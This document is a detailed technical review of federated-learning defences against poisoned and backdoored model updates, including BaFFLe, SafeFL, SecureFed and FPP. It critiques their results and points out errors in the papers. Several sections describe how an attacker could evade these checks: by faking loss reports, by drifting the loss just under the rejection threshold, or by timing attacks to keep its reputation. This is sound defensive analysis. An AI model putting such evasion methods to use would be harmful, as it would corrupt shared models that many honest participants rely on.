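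The condition may be too pessimistic, since it assumes that honest voters misjudge clean models as often as poisoned ones. But the main experiments used a quorum of five, so if only five of ten voters recognise an attack and a liar replaces one of them, the poisoned model is accepted. Andreina and colleagues report no experiment with lying voters.

Voting helps against honest mistakes. If each of ten voters had a 20 percent chance of rejecting a clean model, and their errors were independent, five or more would reject it in only about 3 percent of rounds. Real voters all test the same model, so their errors are unlikely to be fully independent.

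### Why the check starts late

Early in training, the per-class errors change sharply even in clean rounds, so the voters would reject many clean models and delay training. Andreina and colleagues therefore turn BaFFLe on only once the model has begun to stabilize. They argue that this is safe because a backdoor inserted before then quickly disappears as training continues.

To test this, they trained models from scratch and let an attacker poison rounds 100 and 300, before the check was running. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, both backdoors faded within about a round. The backdoors also faded on FEMNIST, a set of handwriting images, though less clearly because the model learned more slowly. The voters began checking around round 530, and the attacker then poisoned every 15th round. BaFFLe missed only one of these later attacks, on FEMNIST.

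The late start is riskier if the attacker keeps poisoning until the check begins. The voters treat recently accepted models as clean, so a backdoor planted just before the start would become part of the history they compare against. The experiment left a gap of about 230 rounds between the last early attack and the start of the check, so it didn't test this case.

### The results of 2020

The main experiments had 100 clients for CIFAR-10 and 3,550 for FEMNIST, with moderately uneven data. In each round, ten clients trained and ten voted. A single attacker used model replacement, sending an update strong enough to turn the global model into roughly the attacker's own. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor made the model label cars in front of a striped background as birds. None of the voters had such pictures, so they could detect the attack only through its side effects.

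Each run started with a model that had reached more than 90 percent accuracy over 10,000 clean rounds. The next 20 rounds built up a history, and the attacker struck three times in the 30 rounds after that. Andreina and colleagues repeated this five times for each of three ways of dividing the data between clients and server. The table gives the range across the three divisions when only clients voted, with a quorum of five.

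| Past changes compared | CIFAR-10: clean rounds rejected | CIFAR-10: attacks missed | FEMNIST: clean rounds rejected | FEMNIST: attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7–2.1% | 0–10% | 0% | 100% |
| 20 | 2.1–2.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 30 | 0–2.1% | 20–60% | 0% | 0–10% |

With 20 past changes, BaFFLe detected every attack and kept its false flag rate below 5 percent, with or without the server's vote. Adding that vote raised the rate on CIFAR-10 to between 2.9 and 4.3 percent. The server alone also detected every attack, but it rejected 11 to 19 percent of clean rounds on CIFAR-10. This is good evidence that asking many clients is better than relying on one test set.

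The 100 percent figure may be too high. Andreina and colleagues chose 20 past changes because that setting did best in their experiments, but an operator with a new task would have no known attacks to tune it on. With ten, the voters missed every attack on FEMNIST. The experiments also included at most 15 attacks for each combination of settings, and a detector that catches all 15 could plausibly have a true miss rate as high as 18 percent.

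The attack on FEMNIST was also easy to detect because it made the model mislabel a whole class. Every voter noticed it, and any quorum from three to nine gave perfect results. On CIFAR-10 the quorum mattered more, and Andreina and colleagues recommend five to seven.

### What a 5 percent false flag rate costs

At a false flag rate of 5 percent, the server would discard about five of 100 clean rounds, and the chance of losing at least one is 99.4 percent. With ten clients training in each round, discarding five rounds wastes 50 contributions. The server has to run about 105 rounds to get 100 accepted ones, which is a small increase if lost time is the only harm.

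The false-positive rate matters more if the server treats a rejection as evidence against a client. If one round in 100 is poisoned and BaFFLe always rejects it, about five of every six rejected rounds will be clean.

### Attackers who know the defence

An attacker who knows the rules can train a backdoor that leaves the per-class errors on its own clean images unchanged, then check on its own data that the model would pass the vote. Andreina and colleagues tested such attackers on CIFAR-10 and told them the number of past changes and the quorum. They report that BaFFLe detected 95 to 100 percent of these attacks. Clients and server voting together missed none. Clients alone missed 11 percent under one of the three data divisions, consistent with one miss in nine attempts. The server alone missed a third of the attacks under two divisions.

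Andreina and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the clients' data. An attacker can control how the model behaves on images it has but can't see the voters' images. The protection should therefore be weaker where clients' data are similar or where the attacker can obtain a good public sample of them. The protection also depends on the backdoor having side effects on clean images, and a backdoor triggered by a mark that never appears in normal images may have very few.

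### The 2025 comparison

*Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) compares BaFFLe with a new detector. In the new detector, the server runs 100 clean test examples per class through each client's model and records how much the model's responses differ between each pair of examples. It then compares these patterns between clients, again using the Local Outlier Factor, and excludes the outliers. This identifies individual clients, but the server needs test data and access to every client's model.

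BaFFLe flags whole rounds rather than individual clients, so Zhang and colleagues counted a round as flagged by their own detector if it flagged at least one client. They compared F1 scores, which fall with both missed attacks and false flags. Their detector scored 15 percent higher than BaFFLe on average with evenly divided data and 20 percent higher with uneven data. BaFFLe did better on the two text datasets than on the three image datasets. Zhang and colleagues explain that the image backdoor, a small square added to the picture, barely reduced accuracy on clean images, so the voters had little to detect.

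They also let attackers poison every round once the attack had begun. With four of ten clients malicious, the backdoor still worked more than 45 percent of the time on average under BaFFLe, about 25 percentage points less often than with no defence. Under their own detector, it worked less than 5 percent of the time on every dataset.

These conditions put BaFFLe at a disadvantage. Zhang and colleagues used only ten past changes in these defence tests, the setting that had failed completely on FEMNIST in 2020. On the image datasets, the attack began after ten rounds, when the models had hardly settled. Four hostile clients out of ten also exceeds even the generous limit of 3.75, though they don't say whether the attackers lied when voting. Andreina and colleagues had designed their test for backdoors triggered by natural features, such as a striped background, and expected other kinds of backdoor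 to need other tests.

BaFFLe did much better when Zhang and colleagues used 20 clients to classify questions from Yahoo Answers. The backdoor worked 2 to 10 percent of the time, but the model's accuracy was 48 to 53 percent, compared with 53 to 56 percent with their own detector. They attribute the lower accuracy to BaFFLe throwing away whole rounds. BaFFLe's check also took 417 to 597 seconds, compared with 20 to 30 for theirs.

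Zhang and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, so the size of their method's lead deserves some caution. Their main objection holds whatever the size of that lead. If a backdoor leaves the errors on clean data unchanged, a vote based on those errors can't detect it, however many clients take part.

### Nobody to suspend

Like any test of the global model alone, BaFFLe can't identify which of the ten contributors was responsible. The server can restore the old model, but it can't single out a client to suspend, so the attacker may be selected again in a later round.

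Discarding whole rounds wastes a lot of training if attackers are common. Suppose that five of 100 clients are hostile and poison every round they join. If the server draws ten clients at random for each round, 42 percent of rounds will include at least one attacker, and BaFFLe would discard all of those rounds even if it made no mistakes. With ten hostile clients, it would discard 67 percent. In the test with ten clients, all of whom trained in every round, BaFFLe without mistakes would have rejected every round after the attack began, and training would have stopped. Suspending the attackers would let the honest clients continue training.

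The votes are the only information BaFFLe produces about individual clients. They are a poor reason to suspend a client, because one that approves a poisoned model may have no pictures of the affected class.

The server could instead ask clients to vote on each contributor's model separately. Rieger, Krauß and colleagues (2022) do this in *CrowdGuard*, where voters examine the activity inside the network as well as its final answers. They argue that a backdoor may leave predictions on normal data unchanged but must alter some of the internal activity. In a range of their experiments, the method identified every poisoned model without flagging a clean one. The checks have to run in trusted execution environments to keep the models private, so the approach mainly suits organisations with suitable hardware. Checking 20 models this way took a voter about 30 seconds.

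*FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) tests overlapping groups of clients, and the server sees only each group's combined model. Suppose one group contains clients 1, 2 and 4, and another contains 2, 3 and 5. If the test is reliable and only the first group fails, clients 2, 3 and 5 are cleared, and 1 and 4 remain suspects. If both groups fail, client 2 alone could be responsible, but so could 1 and 3 together. More groups can narrow this down, but they weaken privacy, because each combined model covers fewer clients and the server can learn more by comparing overlapping groups. If every group fails, the method flags all the clients.

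FedGT can use any test that gives a yes-or-no answer for a group's model, so in principle it could use a BaFFLe vote. The voters would then have to check several models per round. A false flag would also do more harm because it could exclude an honest client, whereas in BaFFLe everyone loses one round.

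## Loss measured by the server on its own test data: SafeFL, 2025

A server that tests each client's model separately gets a loss for every client, which BaFFLe does not provide. The server measures these losses itself, whereas FL-LTD relies on clients to report them honestly. However, the server needs suitable test data and must see the individual models, which rules out ordinary secure aggregation.

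Dou, Wang and colleagues proposed SafeFL in *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) for servers that have no test data of their own. The server builds a small artificial test set from the global models of the first 25 or 30 rounds. After that, it excludes clients for one round at a time if their models have a suspicious loss on the test set.

### Earlier tests and their data

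Testing updates on server data is an old idea. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, scored each update by how much it lowered the loss on a few test examples:

score = loss before the update − loss after it − ρ × (size of the update)²

ρ is a small constant, and the last term penalises large updates. The server discards a fixed number of the lowest-scoring updates and averages the rest. If the starting loss is 0.60, and one update would lower it to 0.50 and another would raise it to 0.90, their scores without the penalty are 0.10 and −0.30. The starting loss is the same for every client, so apart from the penalty, the score ranks clients by the loss after their update. Xie and colleagues chose a ranking because they expected their test to flag honest machines too.

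Zeno's server draws new test examples after the updates arrive, so an attacker can't tailor an update to them. Four examples per round were enough in the experiments, but they have to represent the training data as a whole. When the machines hold different data from one another, Xie and colleagues assume the server has the entire training dataset, which would defeat the purpose of federated learning.

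In *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) tested two similar defences against their own attacks. Error Rate based Rejection removes the client models that most increase the global model's error rate on a validation set, and Loss Function based Rejection removes those that result in a large loss. Loss-based rejection did better, and combining the two added little in most cases. Loss-based rejection worked against attacks designed for the trimmed mean, an average that leaves out the most extreme values of each parameter, but did not work well against attacks designed for Krum.

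Newer systems still need data on the server. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025) assumes a trusted server that can rank all updates by its own loss function. In *A Bayesian Incentive Mechanism for Poison-Resilient Federated Learning* (2025), the server uses a private validation set to decide which updates to accept and pay for. *GuardFed* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reduces the requirement to 1 percent of the training data, from which the server generates another 4 percent. GuardFed scores the direction of an update and the model's fairness between groups instead of its loss, but its requirement shows how much data such tests need. For the three hospitals with 1,000 records between them, the server would need ten real patient records.

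### Making a test set from old models

SafeFL needs no real records. In the first 25 rounds, or 30 for two of the five datasets, the server groups the clients' models by similarity, averages only the largest group and saves the resulting global models. This assumes that most clients are honest and that their models resemble one another. The server then creates 100 artificial examples by repeating four steps at least 5,000 times:

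1. Pick one of the earlier saved models at random, for example the one from round 6.
2. Train a copy of it on the artificial examples for 15 steps.
3. Measure how far the result is from the model saved 15 rounds later, in round 21.
4. Adjust the inputs and labels of the artificial examples slightly to reduce that distance.

In the hospital example, the single parameter w went from 0 to 0.8, 1.2 and 1.4. One artificial record with a best value of 1.6 reproduces this path exactly, because each step moves w halfway from its current value to 1.6. No hospital's own data have a best value of 1.6, and the artificial record captures only the combined effect of the hospitals' data on the model.

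Dou and colleagues don't require the artificial examples to look like the clients' data, as long as honest and malicious models perform differently on them. But honest models can also perform very differently from each other. Once w has settled at 1.6, hospital A returns 2.8, B returns 1.8 and C returns 1.3. On the artificial record, their losses are 1.44, 0.04 and 0.09, so A's loss is 16 times C's even though A trained honestly.

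The server makes the test set only once, so it won't reflect later changes in the clients' data. It may not stay secret either. The clients receive the same global models during training, so an attacker could save them and build a similar test set.

### The median rule

In the first variant, SafeFL-ML, the server calculates the loss of every client's model on the artificial examples and flags each client whose loss is above the median. It then weights the remaining clients in inverse proportion to their losses.

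Suppose ten honest clients have losses of 0.50, 0.51 and so on up to 0.59. The median is 0.545, so the server keeps the five clients with losses from 0.50 to 0.54 and flags the other five, even though the highest loss it keeps and the lowest it flags differ by only 0.01. As long as no two losses are equal, the rule flags five of ten clients in every round, whether four of them are attackers or none are.

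The printed formula for the weights also appears to be wrong. It divides each remaining client's inverse loss by the sum for all ten clients, including the flagged ones. The five remaining clients' weights then add up to only 0.52, and since the server averages whole models, this would shrink every parameter to about half its size. The actual program presumably divides by the sum for the remaining clients.

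SafeFL-ML treats half the clients as suspicious regardless of how close their losses are to the median. Dou and colleagues warn that this can exclude valuable data and make the model worse, and they offer the second variant as a remedy. They also limit the damage by ignoring a flagged client's model for that round only. They reason that attackers may attack in only some rounds and that permanent removal could exclude honest clients.

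This amounts to a one-round suspension with automatic return. It protects an honest client whose loss is slightly above the median in one round and slightly below it in the next. It doesn't help a client like hospital A, whose loss may be above the median every time. Such a client would be suspended in every round and would never influence the model, much as if the server had blocked it.

### The clustering rule

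In the second variant, SafeFL-CL, the server clusters the losses and averages the models in the largest cluster. It uses mean-shift clustering, which repeatedly moves each value to the average of the values near it and then groups the values that end up in the same place. If "near" means within 0.1, the ten losses above all move to 0.545 and the server flags nobody. If three of the clients were attackers with losses of 1.20, 1.25 and 1.30, those values would form a separate cluster, and the server would keep the seven honest clients.

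SafeFL-CL can also exclude a client with an unusually low loss, whereas SafeFL-ML gives it more weight. Suppose an attacker has rebuilt the test set and trained a harmful model to have a loss of 0.05 on it, while the nine honest clients have losses from 0.50 to 0.58. The attacker's model would make up about 72 percent of the average under SafeFL-ML. Dou and colleagues tested an adaptive attacker who knew the defence and every client's model, but they don't mention one who tried to rebuild the test set.

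### The results for SafeFL

Dou and colleagues used five image datasets: MNIST, FEMNIST, CIFAR-10, STL-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. All 100 to 400 clients took part in each of the 1,000 to 2,000 rounds, and the 30 percent that were malicious attacked every time. The Trim attack pushes the global model in the opposite direction to honest training. The Scaling attack plants a backdoor and enlarges the update, and the distributed backdoor attack (DBA) divides the backdoor's trigger among four groups of attackers. In two mixed attacks, half the attackers used DBA and the others used Trim or Scaling.

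The table gives the range for SafeFL-CL across the five datasets.

| Attack | Clients classified correctly | Honest clients flagged | Attackers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98–100% | 0–2% | – |
| Trim | 96–100% | 0–5% | 0–1% |
| Scaling | 94–100% | 0–6% | 0–10% |
| DBA | 98–100% | 0–2% | 0–3% |
| Trim and DBA | 96–100% | 0–6% | 0% |
| Scaling and DBA | 96–100% | 0–4% | 0–3% |
| Adaptive | 94–97% | 4–9% | 0–3% |

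The last two columns swap the paper's labels for false positive and false negative rates, which appear to be reversed. Under the adaptive attack on FEMNIST, for example, Dou and colleagues report 94 percent accuracy, a false positive rate of 0 and a false negative rate of 9 percent. Only 30 percent of clients were attackers, so if SafeFL-CL had missed 9 percent of them and flagged no honest clients, its accuracy would have been about 97 percent. Flagging 9 percent of the honest clients and missing no attackers gives the reported 94 percent. The same swap makes the other results consistent with their reported accuracies.

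On FEMNIST, the server excluded about 19 of 210 honest clients (9 percent) per round. This average doesn't show whether the server excluded the same 19 clients every round or different ones each time, in which case each client would miss about one round in 11.

The results for SafeFL-ML can't come from the median rule as described. With 30 attackers among 100 clients, a rule that flags 50 clients must flag at least 20 honest ones, so it can classify at most 80 percent correctly. With no attackers, the limit is 50 percent. Dou and colleagues report 87 to 100 percent under the six attacks and 92 to 99 percent without an attack. They must have used a different rule or counted the errors differently, so these figures are weak evidence of how well a median rule works.

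The figures for SafeFL-CL are consistent but depend on the clustering method. The version in the table uses K-means to group the models in the early rounds and mean-shift to group the losses. On CIFAR-10, it classified 95 to 100 percent of clients correctly under the six attacks. Using mean-shift for both steps lowered this to between 72 and 83 percent, and K-means followed by a third method, DBSCAN, gave 70 to 87 percent. A detector that never flagged anyone would classify 70 percent of clients correctly. Without known attacks to test against, an operator could not easily find the right combination.

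SafeFL-CL worked well on uneven data. By default, Dou and colleagues gave half of each class's examples to one group of clients and spread the rest over the others, except on FEMNIST, which is naturally uneven. On CIFAR-10 they varied this share from 10 to 90 percent, and accuracy stayed between 92 and 100 percent. The 10 percent setting gives every group an equal share, because there are ten classes, although they call it extremely uneven. When each client had only three of the ten classes, accuracy was 92 to 99 percent.

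One reason may be that each client, as the paper describes the training, takes only one step from the global model before returning the result, so honest models have little chance to diverge. In ordinary federated averaging, clients often take many steps. A client with data from only three of the ten classes could then return a model that performs badly on the other seven, and the test may flag many more honest clients.

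The exclusions did little harm to the global model. On CIFAR-10 with no attack, the model reached 84 percent accuracy under SafeFL-CL and 85 percent under plain averaging. Under the Trim attack, its accuracy was 81 percent with SafeFL-CL and 23 percent with the trimmed mean. SafeFL-CL increased the running time modestly and needed at most 22.4 gigabytes of extra storage. Dou and colleagues warn that storing and using many global models could expose information about the clients' data.

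### SecureFed's trust score

Kavuri, Mhatre and colleagues (2025), in *SecureFed*, combine the loss on server data with two other measurements. The server first compresses the updates to a few numbers each and gives every client an anomaly score, A, for how unusual its update looks. It then applies each update to a temporary copy of the global model, measures the loss L on a validation set, and records the size of the update, G. The trust score is

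trust = α × (1 − A / τ) + β × (1 − L / largest L) + γ × G / largest G

where τ is a threshold for the anomaly score, and α, β and γ set the importance of each part. Depending on their trust, clients go into a high, uncertain or low zone, and the server gives each zone a different weight in the average.

The last part of the formula is odd because it rewards large updates, which Zeno penalises. Suppose all three parts count equally. An honest client with an anomaly score of half the threshold, half the largest loss and a fifth of the largest update gets (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.4. An attacker with an anomaly score of 80 percent of the threshold, the largest loss and the largest update gets (0.2 + 0 + 1) / 3, which is also 0.4. Kavuri and colleagues don't publish the values they used.

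The evidence for SecureFed is thin. The experiment trained 20 clients on evenly divided MNIST data for three rounds, and the attackers changed the labels of a single class. With 48 percent of clients malicious, SecureFed's accuracy was 92.5 percent, compared with 84.4 percent for plain averaging. (48 percent of 20 clients isn't a whole number, so the true share was probably 45 or 50 percent.) With 30 percent malicious, the gain was only 0.4 percentage points. SecureFed detected 75 percent of the attackers, or 38 percent without the validation loss, which suggests the loss was useful. But the paper doesn't report a false flag rate, so SecureFed may have reached 75 percent by flagging many honest clients too.

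Kavuri and colleagues also used real handwritten digits from another collection as the validation set, instead of synthetic data, so the experiment shows only that a server with good test data can detect some mislabelling. They acknowledge that unusual updates are a less reliable sign of an attack when clients' data differ, a case they didn't test.

### Other clients or the client's own past

Both systems compare each client with the others in the same round and do not use its earlier losses. Kavuri and colleagues plan to add past performance to their trust score. SafeFL's server already calculates every participating client's loss in every round, so keeping a history would require storing only one more number per client per round.

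Suppose ten clients have trained for 50 rounds. Client P has unusual data, and its loss on the server's test set has been 1.60 for the last five rounds. Client Q's loss has been 0.70, which is also the median. In round 51, Q's loss doubles to 1.40. The other eight clients stay at 0.45, 0.50, 0.60, 0.65, 0.70, 0.80, 0.95 and 1.10, so the median rises to 0.75.

One simple rule flags any loss more than twice the round's median. Another flags any loss more than 1.5 times the client's own average over the previous five rounds.

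| Client | Average, rounds 46–50 | Round 51 | Compared with the median | Compared with its own past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.60 | 1.60 | 2.1 times: flag | 1.0 times: no flag |
| Q | 0.70 | 1.40 | 1.9 times: no flag | 2.0 times: flag |

The first rule flags P, although P has not changed, and misses Q because losses as high as 1.10 are normal in this group. SafeFL's stricter median rule would flag Q in round 51, but it would also flag P and the three clients with losses of 0.80, 0.95 and 1.10. If the other clients' losses were all close to 0.70, comparing clients within the round would be enough to detect Q.

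Neither flag proves that a client is malicious. P may be an honest hospital with unusual patients, or an attacker who has sent harmful updates since the first round. Comparing P with its own past can't detect such an attacker, because there are no readings from before the attack. Q may have begun an attack, its software may have broken, or its data may have changed for a legitimate reason.

SafeFL compares clients within a round, so it doesn't need recent readings from each client, as a comparison with the client's own past would. It therefore also works when few clients take part. With only 20 percent of clients selected per round, SafeFL-CL classified 92 to 100 percent of them correctly on CIFAR-10.

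The server can combine the two comparisons by dividing each loss by the round's median before comparing it with the client's history. Q then jumps from 1.0 to 1.9, while P drops slightly from 2.3 to 2.1, so a rule for sudden increases flags only Q. Dividing by the median also helps when a harmful update gets through and damages the global model from which all clients start the next round. If every loss rose by 60 percent, the second rule would flag all ten clients, but their losses relative to the median would stay the same. A rise shared by all clients suggests a problem with the global model, so the server has to check that model.

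## A jump in the global loss, with a penalty for everyone in the round: FPP, 2024

Like BaFFLe, Fast, Private, and Protected (FPP) tests only the global model, so it works with secure aggregation. After a bad round, it discards the model and lowers the reputation of every client that trained in that round. A client's reputation is a score between 0 and 1 that affects how often the server selects it. Attackers should appear in bad rounds more often than honest clients, so their reputations should gradually fall below those of honest clients. Assumpcao and Villas presented the system at an IEEE conference in 2024 and describe it in *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025).

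### One round of FPP

Every client starts with a reputation of 1. In the main experiments, which had 12 clients, a round went as follows:

1. The server draws nine clients, favouring those with higher reputations, and sends them the global model.
2. Each of the nine measures the model's loss on its own data and reports it.
3. The server averages the nine losses. If the average is more than 1.25 times an earlier reference loss, the server discards the model and restores the last one it approved. It also multiplies the reputation of each client that trained in the previous round by 0.85, and draws nine clients again.
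4. Otherwise, the server approves the model and multiplies those clients' reputations by 1.2, up to a maximum of 1.
5. The six clients with the highest losses train the model, and the server averages their updates.

If the reference loss is 0.80, the limit is 1.00, so an average of 0.95 passes but 1.10 doesn't. Unlike FL-LTD, FPP ignores falls in the loss, so it never penalises clients for learning quickly.

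Training on the clients with the highest losses is meant to speed up learning when clients' data differ. The server needs each client's loss to rank them, so secure aggregation hides only the updates.

A single client can also change the outcome by misreporting its loss. Suppose the reference loss is 0.80 and eight honest clients report 0.80 for a clean model. If a ninth client reports anything above 2.60, the average exceeds 1.00, and the server discards the round and penalises the clients that trained in it. If the ninth client instead reports zero, it can hide a poisoned model whose loss for the other eight is as high as 1.12. FPP penalises clients only for rounds in which they trained, so a client that raises false alarms about other clients' rounds keeps its own reputation. Using the median of the nine reports would prevent one extreme value from deciding the outcome.

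### Which earlier loss counts

Assumpcao and Villas write that they compare the new average with the previous round's loss, but their algorithm compares it with a saved value labelled as the last approved model's loss. But when the server approves a model, the algorithm saves the previous round's loss instead of the new one.

The differences matter after an attack. In the example below, the loss has been steady at 1.00, and attacks raise it to 5.00 in rounds 22 and 24.

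| Round | Average loss | Limit using the last approved loss | Limit in the text | Limit in the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 22 | 5.00 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 23 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 6.25 | 1.25 |
| 24 | 5.00 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 6.25 |

Under the rule in the text, the discarded model's loss sets the limit for round 23, so a second attack straight after the first would pass. Under the printed algorithm, that loss sets the limit for round 24, so the attack in that round passes. Neither result can be intended, and the code that Assumpcao and Villas published may not have this problem. The limit should be based on the loss of the last approved model, and the rest of this section assumes that it is unless stated otherwise.

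### The break-even share of bad rounds

The Portuguese-language sister paper *Rápido, Privado e Protegido*, by Assumpção and Villas, describes a closely related system called RPP and explains why every trainer in a bad round is penalized. Secure aggregation hides which trainer sent the harmful update, so the server puts them all under suspicion and lets them recover in later rounds.

With FPP's values, recovery is quick. One bad round and one good round multiply a reputation by 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02, so a single good round more than cancels a bad one. To find the share of bad rounds at which a reputation neither rises nor falls over time, let p be that share and take logarithms, which turn the repeated multiplication into a sum:

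p × ln 0.85 + (1 − p) × ln 1.2 = 0

p = ln 1.2 / (ln 1.2 − ln 0.85) = 0.182 / (0.182 + 0.163) ≈ 0.53

A client's reputation therefore keeps falling only if more than about 53 percent of the rounds it trains in are bad. If 60 of 100 are bad, the factors multiply to about 0.09. If 50 are bad, they multiply to 2.7, but the reputation is capped at 1. Without this maximum, an attacker could train honestly for ten rounds, reach a reputation of 6.2, and then attack 11 times before its reputation fell below 1. Assumpcao and Villas include the maximum in their text but leave it out of their algorithm.

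An attacker can exploit the break-even point by poisoning only every second round it trains in. If the other rounds are good, its reputation alternates between 0.85 and 1 throughout training. The server discards half of the attacker's rounds and never becomes less likely to select it.

### One or two attackers among 12 clients

How often an honest client is penalized for another client's attack depends on how often the two train together. We can estimate this by assuming the server picks six of the 12 clients uniformly at random each round, attackers poison every round they join, and FPP flags exactly those rounds.

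An honest client trains alongside five of the other 11 clients, so a single attacker is among them 5/11 of the time, or about 45 percent. This is below the break-even point, so the honest client's reputation tends to recover slowly, by an average of 2.6 percent per round of training. The attacker's reputation falls by 15 percent every time it trains.

With two attackers, there is a 27 percent chance (6/11 × 5/10) that neither is among the other five clients. About 73 percent of an honest client's rounds are therefore bad, so its reputation falls too, typically by 6 or 7 percent each time it trains. After training ten times, an honest client's reputation would be about 0.5 and an attacker's about 0.2.

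Lowering the honest clients' reputations does little damage by itself, because the server draws clients according to their relative reputations. Halving every client's reputation would not change the odds of drawing any of them. As the attackers' reputations fall further behind, the server draws them less often, more rounds are good, and the honest clients' reputations start to recover.

FPP, however, chooses the six evaluators with the highest reported losses as trainers, rather than six clients at random, and an attacker can always report a high loss. While reputations are equal, the attacker therefore trains whenever it is among the nine evaluators, which is in 75 percent of rounds instead of 50. Of the rounds in which an honest client trains, the share that are bad rises from 45 to 71 percent, so even a single attacker can lower honest reputations at first. This reverses once the server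 draws the attacker as an evaluator in fewer than about 57 percent of rounds, which happens when its reputation is roughly 60 percent of everyone else's.

### Nine places for 12 clients

A low reputation excludes a client less effectively when the server needs nine evaluators from a pool of 12, because the server leaves out only three clients each round. The table compares this case with a larger group of 345 clients, from which the server draws 32. The table assumes that the server draws clients one at a time in proportion to their reputations, and that all the honest clients have a reputation of 1.

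| Attacker's reputation | Chance of selection, 9 of 12 | Chance of selection, 32 of 345 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 9.3% |
| 0.5 | 52% | 4.8% |
| 0.05 | 7% | 0.5% |

Halving the attacker's reputation roughly halves its chance of selection in the large group, but reduces it by less than a third in the small group. Even with a reputation of 0.05, the attacker is selected about once every 14 rounds, and it can then get to train by reporting a high loss.

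With four attackers among the 12 clients, only eight are honest, so at least one of the nine evaluators must be an attacker, however low the attackers' reputations are. If that attacker always reports a high loss and poisons the model, the server discards every round and training stops.

A client's reputation also falls to 0.05 slowly, after about 18 penalties with no good rounds in between (0.85^18 ≈ 0.054). With six clients training per round, the server would have discarded about 90 honest contributions by then.

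Assumpcao and Villas give a different rule for choosing trainers when they explain a diagram, saying that the server picks the evaluators with the highest reputations instead of the highest losses. This rule would exclude an attacker much sooner, because a client whose reputation had fallen behind could rarely train again. An unlucky honest client would also have little chance to recover. Their reported results fit the loss-based rule better, because the reputation of an attacker that stopped training early could hardly have fallen to 0.05.

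### Slow drift

As with FL-LTD, limiting each round's increase does not limit the total increase. If each approved loss becomes the new reference, attackers can raise the loss by 24 percent per round without exceeding the 25 percent tolerance. After ten such rounds, the loss is about 8.6 times its starting value (1.24¹⁰). A loss that starts at 0.50 would reach about 1.82 after six rounds, above the 1.79 of a model that guesses evenly among six classes, and about 4.30 after ten.

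The attackers would lose no reputation, because FPP would count all ten rounds as good. *A Survey on Secure and Private Federated Learning Using Blockchain* (2023) calls this kind of attack "frog-boiling", in which an adversary does damage while staying within the threshold for rejection. *A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) traces a similar idea, adding slightly more poisoned data each time, to Rubinstein and colleagues.

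A lone attacker would find it hard to raise the loss ten times in a row. It must train in all ten rounds, because honest training would otherwise bring the loss back down. If it trains in 75 percent of rounds, its chance of training in ten in a row is about 6 percent. It must also judge each update well enough to stay just under the limit, although it can compute the new loss on its own data. Several attackers working together would find it easier.

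The algorithm as printed happens to limit drift more tightly, because its saved loss is one round behind. Each loss can be at most 1.25 times the loss two rounds earlier, so the loss can rise steadily by 11.8 percent per round and roughly triple in ten rounds. RPP also has a second, lower threshold. An increase of 15 to 25 percent leaves the model in place but slightly lowers its trainers' reputation.

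A stricter rule would compare each model's loss with the lowest loss of any model the server has approved. A second increase of 24 percent would then exceed the limit. But if the clients' data changed and the task became harder, the server might never approve a model again.

FPP's usual reference has the same problem when the data change suddenly. Suppose winter arrives and every model's loss rises by 40 percent. The server rejects the current model and restores the last approved one, but that model now has a high loss as well. FPP doesn't test it again, so the limit still reflects the old data. Each new round starts from the same old model, and unless one round of training brings the loss under the limit, the server rejects the result and penalises every client that trained. Testing the old and new models on the same nine clients would solve this, though the server would have to send them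 a second model. It would also remove the random differences that come from averaging over a different group of clients each time.

### Restoring an earlier model

Assumpcao and Villas restore an earlier model because in their experiments a severe attack could permanently ruin the global model, even if many honest rounds followed. The server only has to keep one extra model. Restoring it works if the server detects the attack immediately. If the attack raises the loss slowly, or adds a backdoor without changing the loss, the last approved model is already poisoned.

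In *FedRecover*, Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022) studied how to recover from attacks that the server discovers late. They point out that going back to an earlier model may fail because the server doesn't know in which round the attack began. The server could remove the attackers and retrain from scratch, but the remaining clients would have to do as much work as in the original training.

FedRecover also starts again from a new model but estimates most of the clients' updates instead of asking for them. During the original training, the server stores every global model and every client's update. It uses these to calculate how each remaining client would probably have changed the new model. To stop errors from building up, it asks the clients for real updates in the first and last rounds, at regular intervals in between, and whenever an estimate looks too large. In one test on MNIST with 40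 malicious clients, a backdoor worked every time before recovery and 1 percent of the time afterwards. Training from scratch did equally well, but FedRecover saved the clients 88 percent of the work on average.

*Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) presents Crab, a system that reduces the storage needed for recovery and the number of rounds to repeat. Crab stores data only from the rounds in which the global model changed most, and only from the clients that contributed most to those changes. Once the server has identified the attackers, it estimates how strongly they influenced each stored model. It then starts recovery from the latest model for which this influence is below a threshold.

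Both methods need stored updates from individual clients and a list of the attackers, and FPP has neither under secure aggregation. It could keep several older global models, so that an operator who noticed a slow drift could restore one from before it began. If a backdoor never affected the loss, the operator would have to guess which model to restore.

### What the record of bad rounds can reveal

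Collective penalties under secure aggregation predate FPP. *Quality Inference in Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation* (Pejó, Tótth and Biczók, 2020) subtracted one point from every client in a round that made the global model less accurate. It also added a point for every client in a round that improved the model more than the previous round did, and subtracted a point from every client in a round that improved it less than the next round did.

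FPP tests the scores over 100 rounds with evenly divided image data. With five clients and two training per round, a single attacker that reversed its updates finished 23 to 27 points below the average honest score. With one attacker among 100 clients and ten training per round, the gap was only 1.4 to 5 points. Each client in the larger group trained about ten times, compared with 40 in the smaller one, and shared each round with more clients. Scoring everyone in a round together therefore separates attackers from honest clients slowly in large groups, even though a low reputation excludes a client more effectively there.

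Pejó and colleagues regard their result mainly as a privacy leak. They mislabelled the clients' data to different degrees and showed that the scores could roughly rank clients by data quality, even though secure aggregation hid every update. FPP's reputations may reveal the same kind of information, since a hospital with badly labelled records could get a lower reputation than its peers.

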